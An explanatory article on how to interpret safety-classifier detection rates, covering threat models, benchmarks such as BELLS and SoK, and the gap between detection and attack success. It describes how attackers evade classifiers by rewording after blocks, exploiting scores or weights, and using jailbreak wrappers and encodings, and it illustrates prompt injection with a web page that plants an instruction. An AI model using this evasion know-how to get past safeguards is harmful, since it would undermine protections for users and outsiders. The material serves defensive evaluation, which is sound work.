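# What a safety classifier's detection rate means under different threat models

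## What a safety classifier does and what its detection rate counts

A safety classifier is a model or rule that labels an AI system's input, its output, or a whole exchange as harmful or acceptable. Companies that run large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT) use classifiers to catch, for instance, requests for help with chemical weapons or computer intrusion. Developers often describe how well a classifier works by its detection rate, the share of harmful items in a given test that it flags. Statisticians call this recall, or the true-positive rate.

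Developers also train the models themselves to refuse harmful requests, but they use classifiers because that training can fail. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Suppose a restaurant chain's chat assistant must keep the recipe for the house sauce secret. A customer who gets the recipe by asking for a scene from a play in which a cook reads it aloud has jailbroken the assistant. If the same approach works for most of the chain's secret recipes, it is a universal jailbreak. The share required varies from study to study. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) requires the vast majority of queries in a domain, while Anthropic, the AI developer that published the paper, elsewhere refers to a majority of questions.

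In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in material that the model reads while working for a user. For example, a restaurant owner adds a line to his web page telling any AI system to recommend his soup. When a tourist asks an assistant to compare menus, it reads the line and recommends the soup. Red teaming means having people or programs try to break a system to find its weaknesses. A restaurant chain might pay a dozen cooks to spend a week trying to get a confidential sauce recipe out of its own assistant and to write down whatever worked.

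### Where the classifier sits

An input classifier scores the user's prompt before the model answers. It can stop a bad request early, but its score is based only on the prompt. An output classifier scores the answer. Sharma and colleagues' version produces a new score at every token (a word or piece of a word) as the model writes, and the system cuts the answer off as soon as a score passes a set limit. An output classifier can miss a harmful answer that looks innocent without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could exploit this, and replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with its prompt.

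A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input. Activations are the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. Because the model has to compute them anyway, running the probe takes almost no extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model as the classifier.

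Developers combine these types. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues ran on live traffic, a probe scored every exchange and sent about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. For those exchanges, the system averaged the two scores. A published detection rate may be for either stage alone or for both together.

The classifier also needs a written policy that defines harm. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI wrote a taxonomy of biological content that separates weaponization and high-risk dual-use work from general scientific explanation. Some classifiers learn the policy from labelled examples, while others are language models that reason from its text each time. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, its own reasoning-based classifier. For both kinds, the policy determines which test items count as harmful,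 so two developers with different policies can report different detection rates for identical behaviour.

### Scores, thresholds and four counts

What comes out of most classifiers is a score. In the notation of Kramár and colleagues, a probe computes a number *f*(*X*) from the activations *X*, adds a constant *b*, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1 with a function σ. The system flags the item if

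σ(*f*(*X*) + *b*) > τ

where τ is the threshold. A lower τ catches more harmful items and also flags more acceptable ones. The choice of τ is the classifier's operating point, and it fixes both error rates together.

Detection also depends heavily on how the token scores are combined into one score for the whole item. Kramár and colleagues tested a simple probe that averaged over all tokens, and it missed 99.13% of attacks placed inside very long prompts, presumably because a few bad tokens barely change an average over hundreds of thousands. Another probe, which built its score from the highest-scoring tokens, missed none of those attacks but also flagged 82.14% of harmless long prompts.

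Once the threshold is set, every test item falls into one of four cells. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 |

The detection rate uses only the top row and is 950 / 1,000, or 95%. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable items that the classifier flags. It uses only the second row and is 50 / 10,000, or 0.5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. It uses the first column and is also 950 / 1,000, or 95%, but it matches the detection rate only because of the counts invented for this example. The flag rate is the share of all items that the classifier flags, which is 1,000 / 11,000, or about 9.1%.

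Precision and flag rate combine the two rows, so they depend on the share of harmful items, which is usually far smaller in live traffic than the one in eleven assumed here. The flag rate is easier to measure because computing it doesn't require knowing which items are harmful. Cunningham and colleagues could report that their system flagged 0.05% of production traffic over a month without judging any of the conversations. To calculate a detection rate for the same month, they would also need to count the harmful conversations that the classifier did not flag.

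These quantities are easy to mix up. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. On a test of synthetic prompts it had a detection rate of 94.8% and no false positives, and 96.2% of all its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) led with "96% accuracy". The outlet later corrected the story, which had described the 5.2% of harmful prompts that the classifier missed as harmless conversations wrongly flagged.

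The accuracy figure also depends on how much of the test is harmful. If the only errors are misses, and misses are 5.2% of the harmful items but 3.8% of all items, then harmful items made up about 73% of the test (3.8 / 5.2). The same classifier, with the same two error rates, would have had an accuracy of 97.4% on a test that was half harmful and about 99.9% on one that was 1% harmful.

### The condition that usually goes missing

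The detection rate survives a change in the proportion of harmful items. It does not survive a change in what kind of harmful items they are. Written out in full, it is a conditional probability:

detection rate = P(flag | harmful, item drawn from *Q*)

where *Q* is the test distribution, meaning the population of items from which the testers took their sample. People who quote the number usually drop *Q*. "The classifier detects 95% of harmful requests" then sounds like a property of the classifier, the way a boiling point is a property of a liquid.

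Kramár and colleagues identify *Q* by adding the name of the test set as a subscript to every error rate. This matters because the rate can vary widely between test sets. They ran one probe at one threshold on several collections of harmful cyber requests. It detected 97.59% of requests wrapped in known jailbreaks, 91.42% of short direct requests, 73.75% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and 57.54% of requests that another language model had rewritten as stories. A developer could truthfully report any of the four as "the detection rate". Oddly, the probe caught the short direct requests more often after the researchers had wrapped them in known jailbreaks, perhaps because the wrapping is itself conspicuous.

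A false-positive rate has its own *Q*, a distribution over acceptable items. The same probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts but 6.71% of legitimate security questions that resemble attacks.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that *Q* for the nuclear classifier was a set of more than 300 synthetic prompts, generated to avoid using users' conversations. Anthropic then ran the classifier on part of its real traffic, which it found "more complex and surprising" than the test. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about the news. The company judged that the classifier still performed well, but its announcement gives a detection rate only for the synthetic prompts.

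OpenAI was more explicit in its safety documentation for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, and stated that the estimate was based on observed conversations with an earlier model and left out every other safeguard. This is not a detection rate, because the denominator is all outputs, and most of those are answers to people who wanted nothing harmful. The figure would be high even if the model complied with a large share of harmful requests.

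### Detected attacks and failed attacks

Many studies instead report an attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that obtain the harmful result from the whole system. An attack can fail without any classifier flagging it, because the model refuses or its answer is useless, so subtracting the attack success rate from one does not give the detection rate.

Suppose the system blocks everything that the classifier flags. Let *d* be the detection rate on a set of attacks, and let *s* be the share of the unflagged attacks that obtain the harmful result. Then

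attack success rate = (1 − *d*) × *s*

1 − attack success rate = *d* + (1 − *d*) × (1 − *s*)

The last term has nothing to do with the classifier, so quoting the whole sum as a detection rate credits the classifier with the model's own refusals and with attacks that would have failed anyway.

The term can be very large. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) measured both quantities in *SoK* for a range of classifiers protecting Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The figures below are their averages over nine attack methods for classifiers that check the prompt.

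| Classifier | Attacks flagged | Attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.3% |
| Perplexity Filter | 4.2% | 76.1% |
| Llama Guard | 29.6% | 77.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 40.3% | 83.7% |
| SelfDefend (direct version) | 57.5% | 84.0% |
| GuardReasoner | 72.0% | 86.5% |

Perplexity Filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, caught about one attack in 24 and had no measurable effect, yet the system that contained it could accurately be described as stopping 76% of attacks. Llama Guard flagged nearly 30% of the attacks but lowered the success rate by only one percentage point, so most of the attacks it flagged would have failed anyway.

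Which attacks a classifier catches can matter more than how many it catches. SelfDefend flagged far more attacks than Prompt Guard, but the two systems ended up almost equally safe. Prompt Guard missed all the harmful requests written in Bengali, but only 4.4% of those succeeded even without a classifier. It caught every attack from an automated method that succeeded 49% of the time without one.

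A prominent figure of 95% has the same ambiguity. Sharma and colleagues report that a model with their classifiers refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts held back from training, while the model alone refused 14%. The classifiers account for most of the refusals, but the 95% is the refusal rate of the whole system, not the classifiers' detection rate. If the model refuses the same attempts with or without the classifiers, the classifiers must have flagged at least about 81% of the attempts (95 minus 14), and they may have flagged all 95%.

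An attack success rate also depends on what counts as a success. Wang and colleagues had a language model grade each answer from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5, so an answer that was somewhat useful to the attacker counted as a failed attack. Some jailbreaks also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two that had evaded older classifiers, and the model's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and to 49% under the other. An attacker who used the first to get past every classifier would therefore get much less accurate answers. A strict grader would record many of those attempts as failures, which would lower the attack success rate even though the classifier had flagged nothing.

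"95% detected" may describe a classifier or the system around it, and the threshold may not be reported. Somebody also chose the attacks used to measure the rate. Before treating it as evidence about deployment, a reader would need to know something about who chose those attacks and who will actually attack the system.

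## Who the attacker is and what counts as an attack

Some people who try to get harmful help from an AI system ask in plain words and give up when the model refuses, while others work at it for weeks. A developer who claims that a classifier stops attackers has to say which ones. Security researchers do this with a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want and know, and what they can do and spend.

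Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that without a threat model, a claim about a defence is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Suppose a developer claims that its classifier stops requests for malware, and a researcher gets one past it after a month of trying. The developer can reply that it never meant to stop anyone so patient, and can say the same about the next failure. A hostile critic can treat one miss in a million as proof that the claim was false. Specifying the attacker in advance rules out both responses. Carlini and colleagues also hold critics to the stated threat model. An attack from outside it may show that a defence is of little use in practice, but it doesn't refute the developer's claim.

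### The parts of a threat model

The usual division is into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For a safety classifier it helps to cut more finely.

An attacker may want an answer to one question or a method that works on hundreds. This goal is distinct from the harm the developer wants to prevent. A teenager who wants a screenshot to show his friends may send the same prompt as a criminal who wants working ransomware, but the developer is mainly concerned about the criminal.

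Knowledge covers whether the attacker knows that there is a classifier, how it works and what its policy counts as harmful. Access is what they can send to the system or change in it. Feedback is what they get back, which may be a full answer, a refusal, a numerical score or nothing at all.

In a draft scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, Anthropic separates expertise in computer intrusion from expertise in prompting language models. Someone who breaks into computer networks professionally may not know how to get around a classifier, and someone who gets around classifiers for fun may not be able to tell working attack code from nonsense.

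An attacker's budget includes more than money. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists limits on the number of queries, computing power and time. A developer can tighten the query limit by suspending accounts, but it can't influence how long an attacker thinks between queries.

Changing any of these parts changes *Q*, the population of harmful items that the detection rate refers to. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in physical systems, states that attack success rates aren't directly comparable across threat models. The same is true of detection rates. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers name the threat actors and the assumptions whenever they state what a safeguard has to achieve.

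### Five attackers, from careless to fully informed

A careless user asks for what they want in plain words. They may not know that a classifier exists, and they don't try to hide anything.

A copier pastes in a jailbreak that someone else has published, which takes almost no skill. But the developer can find the same jailbreaks and train the classifier on them, so copied attacks may be easier to catch than plain requests, as they were for the probe that Kramár and colleagues tested.

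An attacker who adapts to the classifier's verdicts sends a request and, if the system blocks it, rewords it and tries again. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), users of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 get a notice when the system blocks a request and passes it to a weaker model. The notice is useful to people whose harmless requests were blocked, but it also helps attackers learn which wordings failed.

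An attacker who sees the classifier's scores learns more from each failure than one who sees only its verdicts. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a classifier blocks everything above 0.5 and a first attempt scores 0.93. A rewording that scores 0.81 is also blocked, but the attacker now knows that the change helped and can build on it. With only verdicts, the attacker couldn't tell the two attempts apart. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls attacks that use scores "score-based" and those that use only verdicts "decision-based". It also notes that recent black-box methods for fooling predictive models typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

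Someone who has the classifier's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output, can run it on their own computer and try millions of wordings without the developer seeing any of them. They can also compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the score. Anyone who downloads an openly released classifier can do all of this.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines three levels of access that cover most of this range. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, can observe its internal states and can compute gradients. With black-box access and logits, they can only send inputs, but they see the scores behind the output. With generation-only access, they see just the finished text or label. The careless user, the copier and the attacker who adapts to verdicts all have generation-only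 access, so access level alone doesn't distinguish someone who tries once from someone who tries for a month.

An attacker can also have different levels of access to different parts of one system. If a company combines an openly released classifier with a secret language model, an attacker has white-box access to the classifier and generation-only access to the model. A threat model for the system should state the level of access to each.

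Nasr and colleagues assume that every attacker has plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence works at all rather than how much effort it takes to break. They don't consider a defence truly secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day. A developer who mainly wants to discourage hobbyists could reasonably assume less computing power, as long as it reports that assumption.

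### What the attacker should know

Security researchers tend to assume that attackers know nearly everything about the classifier they face, although most know little. This assumption follows a principle from the nineteenth-century Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who said that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The practical reason, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) points out, is that if a defence relies on obscurity, a leak puts the whole system at risk.

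The principle allows some secrets, for which Carlini and colleagues set two conditions: the defender must be able to replace the secret easily after a leak, and an attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system. A cipher's key meets both conditions, but a classifier's threshold meets only the first, because the developer can change it in moments but an attacker who sees scores and verdicts together can soon find it. Weights are harder to extract through queries but slow to replace. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes several weeks of work to rewrite a classifier's rules and retrain it.

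Researchers differ on the minimum knowledge an attacker should have in a test. Carlini and colleagues want tests against an attacker with full knowledge, since a defence that holds against full knowledge also holds against partial knowledge, and the reverse isn't true. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, requires only that the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and be able to send queries, so the weights may stay secret. That seems a fair minimum for a classifier that runs only on the developer's own servers.

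Keeping a defence secret gives some protection. One defence against prompt injection relied on attackers not knowing a hidden prompt. An automated attack by Nasr and colleagues beat it 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with that knowledge. They advise AI companies to give human red-teamers the details of every defence in the system.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

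The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people keep writing "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. The distinction matters for a detection rate because the two have different attackers and victims.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the harm usually falls on outsiders, such as the people whose files the user's ransomware will lock. In a prompt injection, the user is typically the victim, and Nasr and colleagues give leaked private data, deleted files and unauthorized emails as examples of the harm. In NIST's terms, a jailbreaker needs query access, while an injector needs control of a resource that the model will read, such as a document or a web page.

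These attackers differ most in the feedback they get. A jailbreaker reads the answer within seconds. The restaurant owner who added a line about his soup to his web page never sees the tourist's conversation, and if a classifier flags the line, any warning goes to the tourist. The owner may find out weeks later, if at all, whether more tourists are ordering soup. He is close to what *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* calls a "no-box" attacker, who has neither knowledge of a system nor direct access to it.

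He can easily get as much feedback as a jailbreaker, though. He can open an account with the same assistant, point it at his own page and reword the line until the assistant recommends the soup. Outsiders would find it much harder to practise against an assistant that only a company's employees can use. A detection rate for injections should therefore come with a note on whether the attacker could practise.

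The same text can need different labels depending on who wrote it. "Recommend the soup" is an ordinary instruction when the user types it and an attack when a stranger has planted it. A classifier that is given only the text, without its source, can't label both cases correctly.

### How the policy decides what is a miss

Labels depend most on the harm the developer wants to prevent. In July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories of cyber use that it trains Fable 5's classifiers to distinguish.

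| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, malware development | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
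| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing existing malware | Allow |

A request to find security holes in a piece of software is low-risk if other widely available models can find the same holes, and high-risk if they can't. The correct label therefore depends on the software and on what competing models can do at the time, even if the wording of the request is the same. A test item could change from harmful to acceptable because a rival company released a better model.

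In penetration testing, someone tries to break into a company's systems with its permission. Anthropic writes that the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in who is doing the work and under what authorization. A prompt doesn't reliably show either, since anyone can claim to have permission. Because the current policy is to block these requests, letting an honest penetration tester through counts as a miss.

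The policy prohibits emails that trick people into installing malware. Scam emails with no malware or other cyber element are outside the scope of the cyber classifiers, although a separate classifier may block them. If a tester included these scam emails in a cyber benchmark as harmful items, the tester would record a miss each time the classifier allowed one, as Anthropic intended.

An invented example shows how much relabelling can change the results. A test contains 60 requests for malware and 40 requests to find fairly simple vulnerabilities. The classifier flags 57 of the malware requests and 10 of the vulnerability requests. If the policy treats all 100 requests as harmful, the detection rate is 67%. If it treats finding simple vulnerabilities as acceptable, the detection rate is 57 out of 60, or 95%, and the other 10 flags become false positives.

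Anthropic had a similar dispute with much higher stakes. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic answered that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. In its view, the researchers had obtained only routine defensive work.

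The categories Anthropic published in July partly support this. They make an exception for vulnerabilities that other models can find, but they list exploit development as high-risk with no such exception, so the demonstration looks like a miss. Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but that detection rate covers only one technique.

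A developer can also change the policy. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, then rewrote the classifier's rules in August to allow more health and educational questions, such as how to interpret a lab result. In Anthropic's tests, the system diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model after the change. A test set labeled under the launch rules would count many of the newly allowed answers as misses.

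### Averages over attackers

Once the labels are settled, a developer who has measured detection rates for several kinds of attacker must still decide how to combine the results. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Attacker | Detection rate | Share of harmful traffic | Share of expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless user | 99% | 90% | 10% |
| Copier of published jailbreaks | 90% | 9% | 10% |
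| Skilled attacker who adapts | 20% | 1% | 80% |

Expected harm here is the harm that each group would do on average if the classifier let everything through. An average detection rate multiplies each group's rate by its weight and adds the results:

weighted by traffic: 0.90 × 99% + 0.09 × 90% + 0.01 × 20% = 97.4%

weighted by harm: 0.10 × 99% + 0.10 × 90% + 0.80 × 20% = 34.9%

The three figures are all correct, but they measure different things. The classifier flags 97.4% of harmful requests, and the requests it flags account for 34.9% of the expected harm. It flags 20% of the skilled attacker's attacks, which is the lowest rate in the table and therefore the worst case.

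The choice of average also affects what a developer will work on, because a team whose target is the traffic-weighted figure has little reason to work on the attackers who could do most of the damage. Eliminating every miss among careless users would add 0.9 points to the traffic-weighted average and only 0.1 to the harm-weighted average. Raising detection of skilled attackers from 20% to 30% would add 0.1 points to the traffic-weighted average and 8 to the harm-weighted average.

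Weighting by harm is difficult because someone has to estimate the weights. The shares in the table imply that one attempt by a skilled attacker carries 720 times the expected harm of one by a careless user, and nobody can look that number up. If the shares of harm were 30%, 30% and 40% instead, the average would be 64.7%. The AI Security Institute proposes estimating how far safeguards deter real misuse by combining red-teaming results with threat modelling and tests of a model's dangerous capabilities. This still involves guesses, but at least others can see and dispute them.

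### Whether to report the worst case

The argument for reporting the worst case has four premises.

1. Attackers choose their methods and look for ones that work.
2. Some of the people able to find a working method would use it to do severe harm.
3. That harm is large enough to outweigh much of what the classifier prevents elsewhere.
4. Nobody knows how common these people are, so an average can't be relied on to give them the right weight.

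The conclusion is that a developer should report the detection rate against the strongest attacker in its threat model, whatever else it reports.

Attackers choose their methods, so random sampling is a poor guide. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker looking for one may find it.

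The ignorance in the fourth premise is also worse than it sounds, because the traffic a classifier flags misrepresents who is attacking. In the invented example, skilled attackers send 1% of the harmful requests but only about 0.2% of those that the classifier flags. A developer who studied only flagged traffic would underestimate their share by a factor of about five. Skilled attackers also send about 31% of the harmful requests that the classifier misses, which the developer is least likely to see.

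The main objection to a worst-case figure is that most misuse is unsophisticated, so the figure leaves out nearly all of a classifier's everyday work. Some evidence for this comes from a study, described by NIST, of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that criminals use to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 that attackers had altered to evade it. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images, not optimization algorithms. The sample may make attackers look less skilled than they are, because a page that fooled the detector completely would not have been marked as uncertain. Nasr and colleagues, who are otherwise strongly critical of such detectors, accept that they have practical value against unsophisticated attacks.

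The most common attackers are not necessarily the ones who do severe harm. Anthropic argues that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous biology look like ordinary research, and cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. This is good evidence that capable and dangerous people exist, but weaker evidence that they want help from a commercial chatbot or would put much effort into getting past its classifier.

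Severe harm does not always take skill, either. NIST also reports that a New Jersey man used wigs to get fake driver's licences past a face recognition service, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. If crude methods can do that much damage, a high detection rate against them is worth having, and a developer should publish it.

The case for using the worst-case detection rate is strongest where one successful attack could be catastrophic, as with biological weapons. It is weak for something like spam, where the damage grows roughly with the number of messages that get through and the traffic-weighted average is close to what the reader wants. Even for biological weapons, the worst-case rate isn't enough on its own, because two classifiers might both detect 20% of skilled attacks while one stops 99% of careless requests and the other stops 40%. The worst-case rate also depends on which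 attackers the threat model includes. If the classifier detects only 2% of attacks by someone who has the weights, adding that attacker lowers the worst-case rate from 20% to 2% without any change to the classifier. A developer can avoid most of these problems by publishing the detection rate for each type of attacker, so that readers can decide how much each rate should count.

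## What a curated benchmark measures

Most published detection rates come from a curated test, a fixed set of harmful and acceptable items that somebody assembled in advance. When other people use such a test to compare systems, it becomes a benchmark. Its makers have to decide what counts as harm, where the prompts come from and how to disguise them, and each decision can change the detection rate.

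### How a benchmark is built

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) documents the process in unusual detail. It compares 33 systems from 17 developers, some of them specialised safety classifiers and others general-purpose language models instructed to label prompts.

Waibl and colleagues began with a list of harms. Some existing lists had more than 50 categories, and others gave several entries to cyberattacks but only one to assault, drug offences and harassment combined. An uneven list skews the overall detection rate because the rate is an average over items, so a test with five kinds of cyberattack mostly measures detection of cyberattacks. The researchers settled on 11 categories with 100 harmful prompts each, and added 300 harmless prompts.

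For most categories, the researchers wrote 30% of the prompts, took 40% from older public datasets and generated 30% with a language model. Mixing the sources limits the influence of any one author's habits. They also paraphrased the generated prompts, because text from one model can have recognizable patterns that a classifier might flag instead of the harmful content.

Two of the researchers then had to approve every prompt, and they discussed any disagreements. They left out borderline requests, which makes the labels more reliable but also makes the test easier than live traffic, where people send requests that two reasonable reviewers would label differently.

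The benchmark's jailbreak test applies 13 known techniques, including encodings, translation into less common languages and role play, to 720 of its prompts (620 harmful and 100 harmless), producing 6,406 test items. Its creators didn't check whether each jailbreak would work on any particular model, because they think a classifier should block anything that could be dangerous. A classifier with a high detection rate on this test may therefore be catching many attacks that would have failed anyway.

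Scoring a classifier also involves choices. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten openly available classifiers, all language models. Two of them answered the prompt instead of labelling it in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses, and a tester has to decide how to score those responses. The instructions around the prompt can also affect the score. Across seven instruction templates, the accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% on the same prompts, while that of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B varied by only one percentage point.

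### The attacker in a fixed test

A benchmark implies a threat model even if its makers never state one. Each item is a single message, and the label the classifier gives it doesn't affect the rest of the test. The implied attacker uses existing material, sends it once and doesn't react when the system blocks it.

This describes the careless user and the copier but not an attacker who adapts to the classifier, whom researchers study in separate tests.

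Including prompts from an automated attacker doesn't make a benchmark adaptive. BELLS, the predecessor of BELLS-O, included 60 harmful prompts made with PAIR, a method in which one language model repeatedly revises a jailbreak by querying a target. These prompts stayed the same whichever classifier was being tested. Waibl and colleagues dropped such prompts from BELLS-O because they are tied to the model the attacker queried.

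### Catching the wrapping instead of the request

In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) designed BELLS to separate how harmful a request is from whether a jailbreak surrounds it. A single detection rate combines the two. They collected 330 harmless, 330 borderline and 330 harmful prompts, then made more than 5,000 jailbroken versions. GPT-4 proposed the labels and two human experts reviewed them. A prompt entered the borderline or harmful set only if the reviewers agreed.

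The evaluation covered five specialised products and six general-purpose models. The general-purpose models were given a simple instruction to output 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. Some of the results are below.

| System | Harmful requests in jailbreaks, detected | Direct harmful requests, detected | Direct harmless requests, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (general) | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% |
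| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (general) | 89.6% | 78.6% | 6.2% |
| NeMo (specialised) | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% |
| Lakera (specialised) | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% |
| Prompt Guard (specialised) | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard (specialised) | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

(The summary table in the paper has the headings of the two detection columns the wrong way round, as its breakdown by harm category makes clear.)

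LLM Guard caught about 80% of harmful requests inside jailbreaks and almost none of those in plain words. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, the team's blog post about the work, explains that most of the specialised systems flagged anything written in a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. They seem to have learned to recognise the template itself.

The false-positive rates in the table don't show this because they cover only harmless requests without a jailbreak. The researchers left out harmless requests wrapped in a jailbreak, reasoning that the wrapping makes even a harmless request ambiguous. That's defensible, but a system that would flag the hot chocolate recipe could still have a false-positive rate of zero.

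The same omission affects the single score that BELLS uses to rank systems:

BELLS score = ¼ × (detection rate, jailbreaks) + ¼ × (detection rate, direct requests) + ½ × (1 − false-positive rate)

LLM Guard scores 0.70, and 0.50 of that comes from its false-positive rate of zero. A classifier that never flagged anything would also get the 0.50.

Even the detection rate for jailbreaks depends on how the researchers weighted the types of attack. Of the harmful jailbroken prompts, 3,557 used narrative templates, 548 changed the characters or encoding, and 60 came from PAIR. Mariaccia and colleagues gave these groups weights of roughly 70%, 19% and 11%. A classifier that caught every narrative and PAIR prompt but none of the character-level ones would have a detection rate of 81% with those weights, 87% with equal weight for each prompt, and 67% with equal weight for each group. LLM Guard may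 be close to this case, since it caught none of the attacks in two common encodings.

Some apparent misses may be disagreements about policy. GPT-4 flagged all the harmful prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but only 30% of those in the "expert advice" category, and no system flagged even half of that category. The systems seem more likely to have a different idea of harmful advice from the benchmark's than to have all misunderstood the questions. GPT-4 ranked first, but Mariaccia and colleagues acknowledge that it may have had a slight advantage because it helped label the prompts.

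An evaluation of systems available in January and February 2025 found that general-purpose models were better at detecting misuse than specialised classifiers. By the time of BELLS-O, the best specialised classifiers matched the best general models on direct harmful content, with detection rates of 93–96% in both groups. General models still had a higher median detection rate on three of the four jailbreak datasets.

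### The resilience gap

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, makes a similar comparison for whole AI systems. As MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* explains, testers first measure how safely a system answers ordinary hazardous prompts, then apply a standard set of jailbreaks and measure again with the same automated evaluator. The drop is the resilience gap:

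resilience gap = safety score without jailbreaks − safety score with jailbreaks

In the draft version, v0.5, the average score of 39 text models fell by 19.81 percentage points, and 35 of them received a lower safety grade. Five systems that also accept images fell by 25.27 points on average. Using the same evaluator for both measurements is a strength, because a stricter grader in the second round would have widened the gap.

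A system with a smaller gap isn't necessarily safer. Suppose one system falls from 95% to 75% and another from 60% to 55%. The first has a gap four times as large but is still much safer under attack. The gap also depends on which jailbreaks are used, and MLCommons found that a tactic that works well on one system may have little effect on another. Like an attack success rate, the gap reflects the whole system, not just the classifier.

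### A fall from 91% to 34%

Young's study compares how safety classifiers perform on public prompts and new ones. Its 1,445 prompts cover 21 categories. Young took 1,300 of the prompts from public collections and wrote the other 145. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best classifier overall, correctly classified 91.0% of the public prompts and 33.8% of the new ones.

Both figures are accuracies, and 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. The detection rates can only be estimated as ranges from the paper's totals, because Young doesn't report how each classifier did on the 10 harmless new prompts.

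| Classifier | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Detection rate, public | Detection rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

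Qwen3Guard's performance really fell by about as much as reported. LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell by 26 points, but its detection rate hardly changed. Most of that drop came from the different mix of prompts. The classifier rarely flags anything, so it gets nearly all harmless prompts right, and the public set had far more of them.

Young suggests that the classifiers may have trained on the public prompts, which is known as contamination. A model that has memorised the test can score well without being able to recognise new attacks. Contamination is plausible because some of the jailbreaks had been circulating since 2022 or 2023, but Young accepts that the study can't prove it.

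Qwen3Guard's detection rate fell by more than 50 points, and the margin of error on the 145 new prompts is about 8 points, so chance does not plausibly explain the drop.

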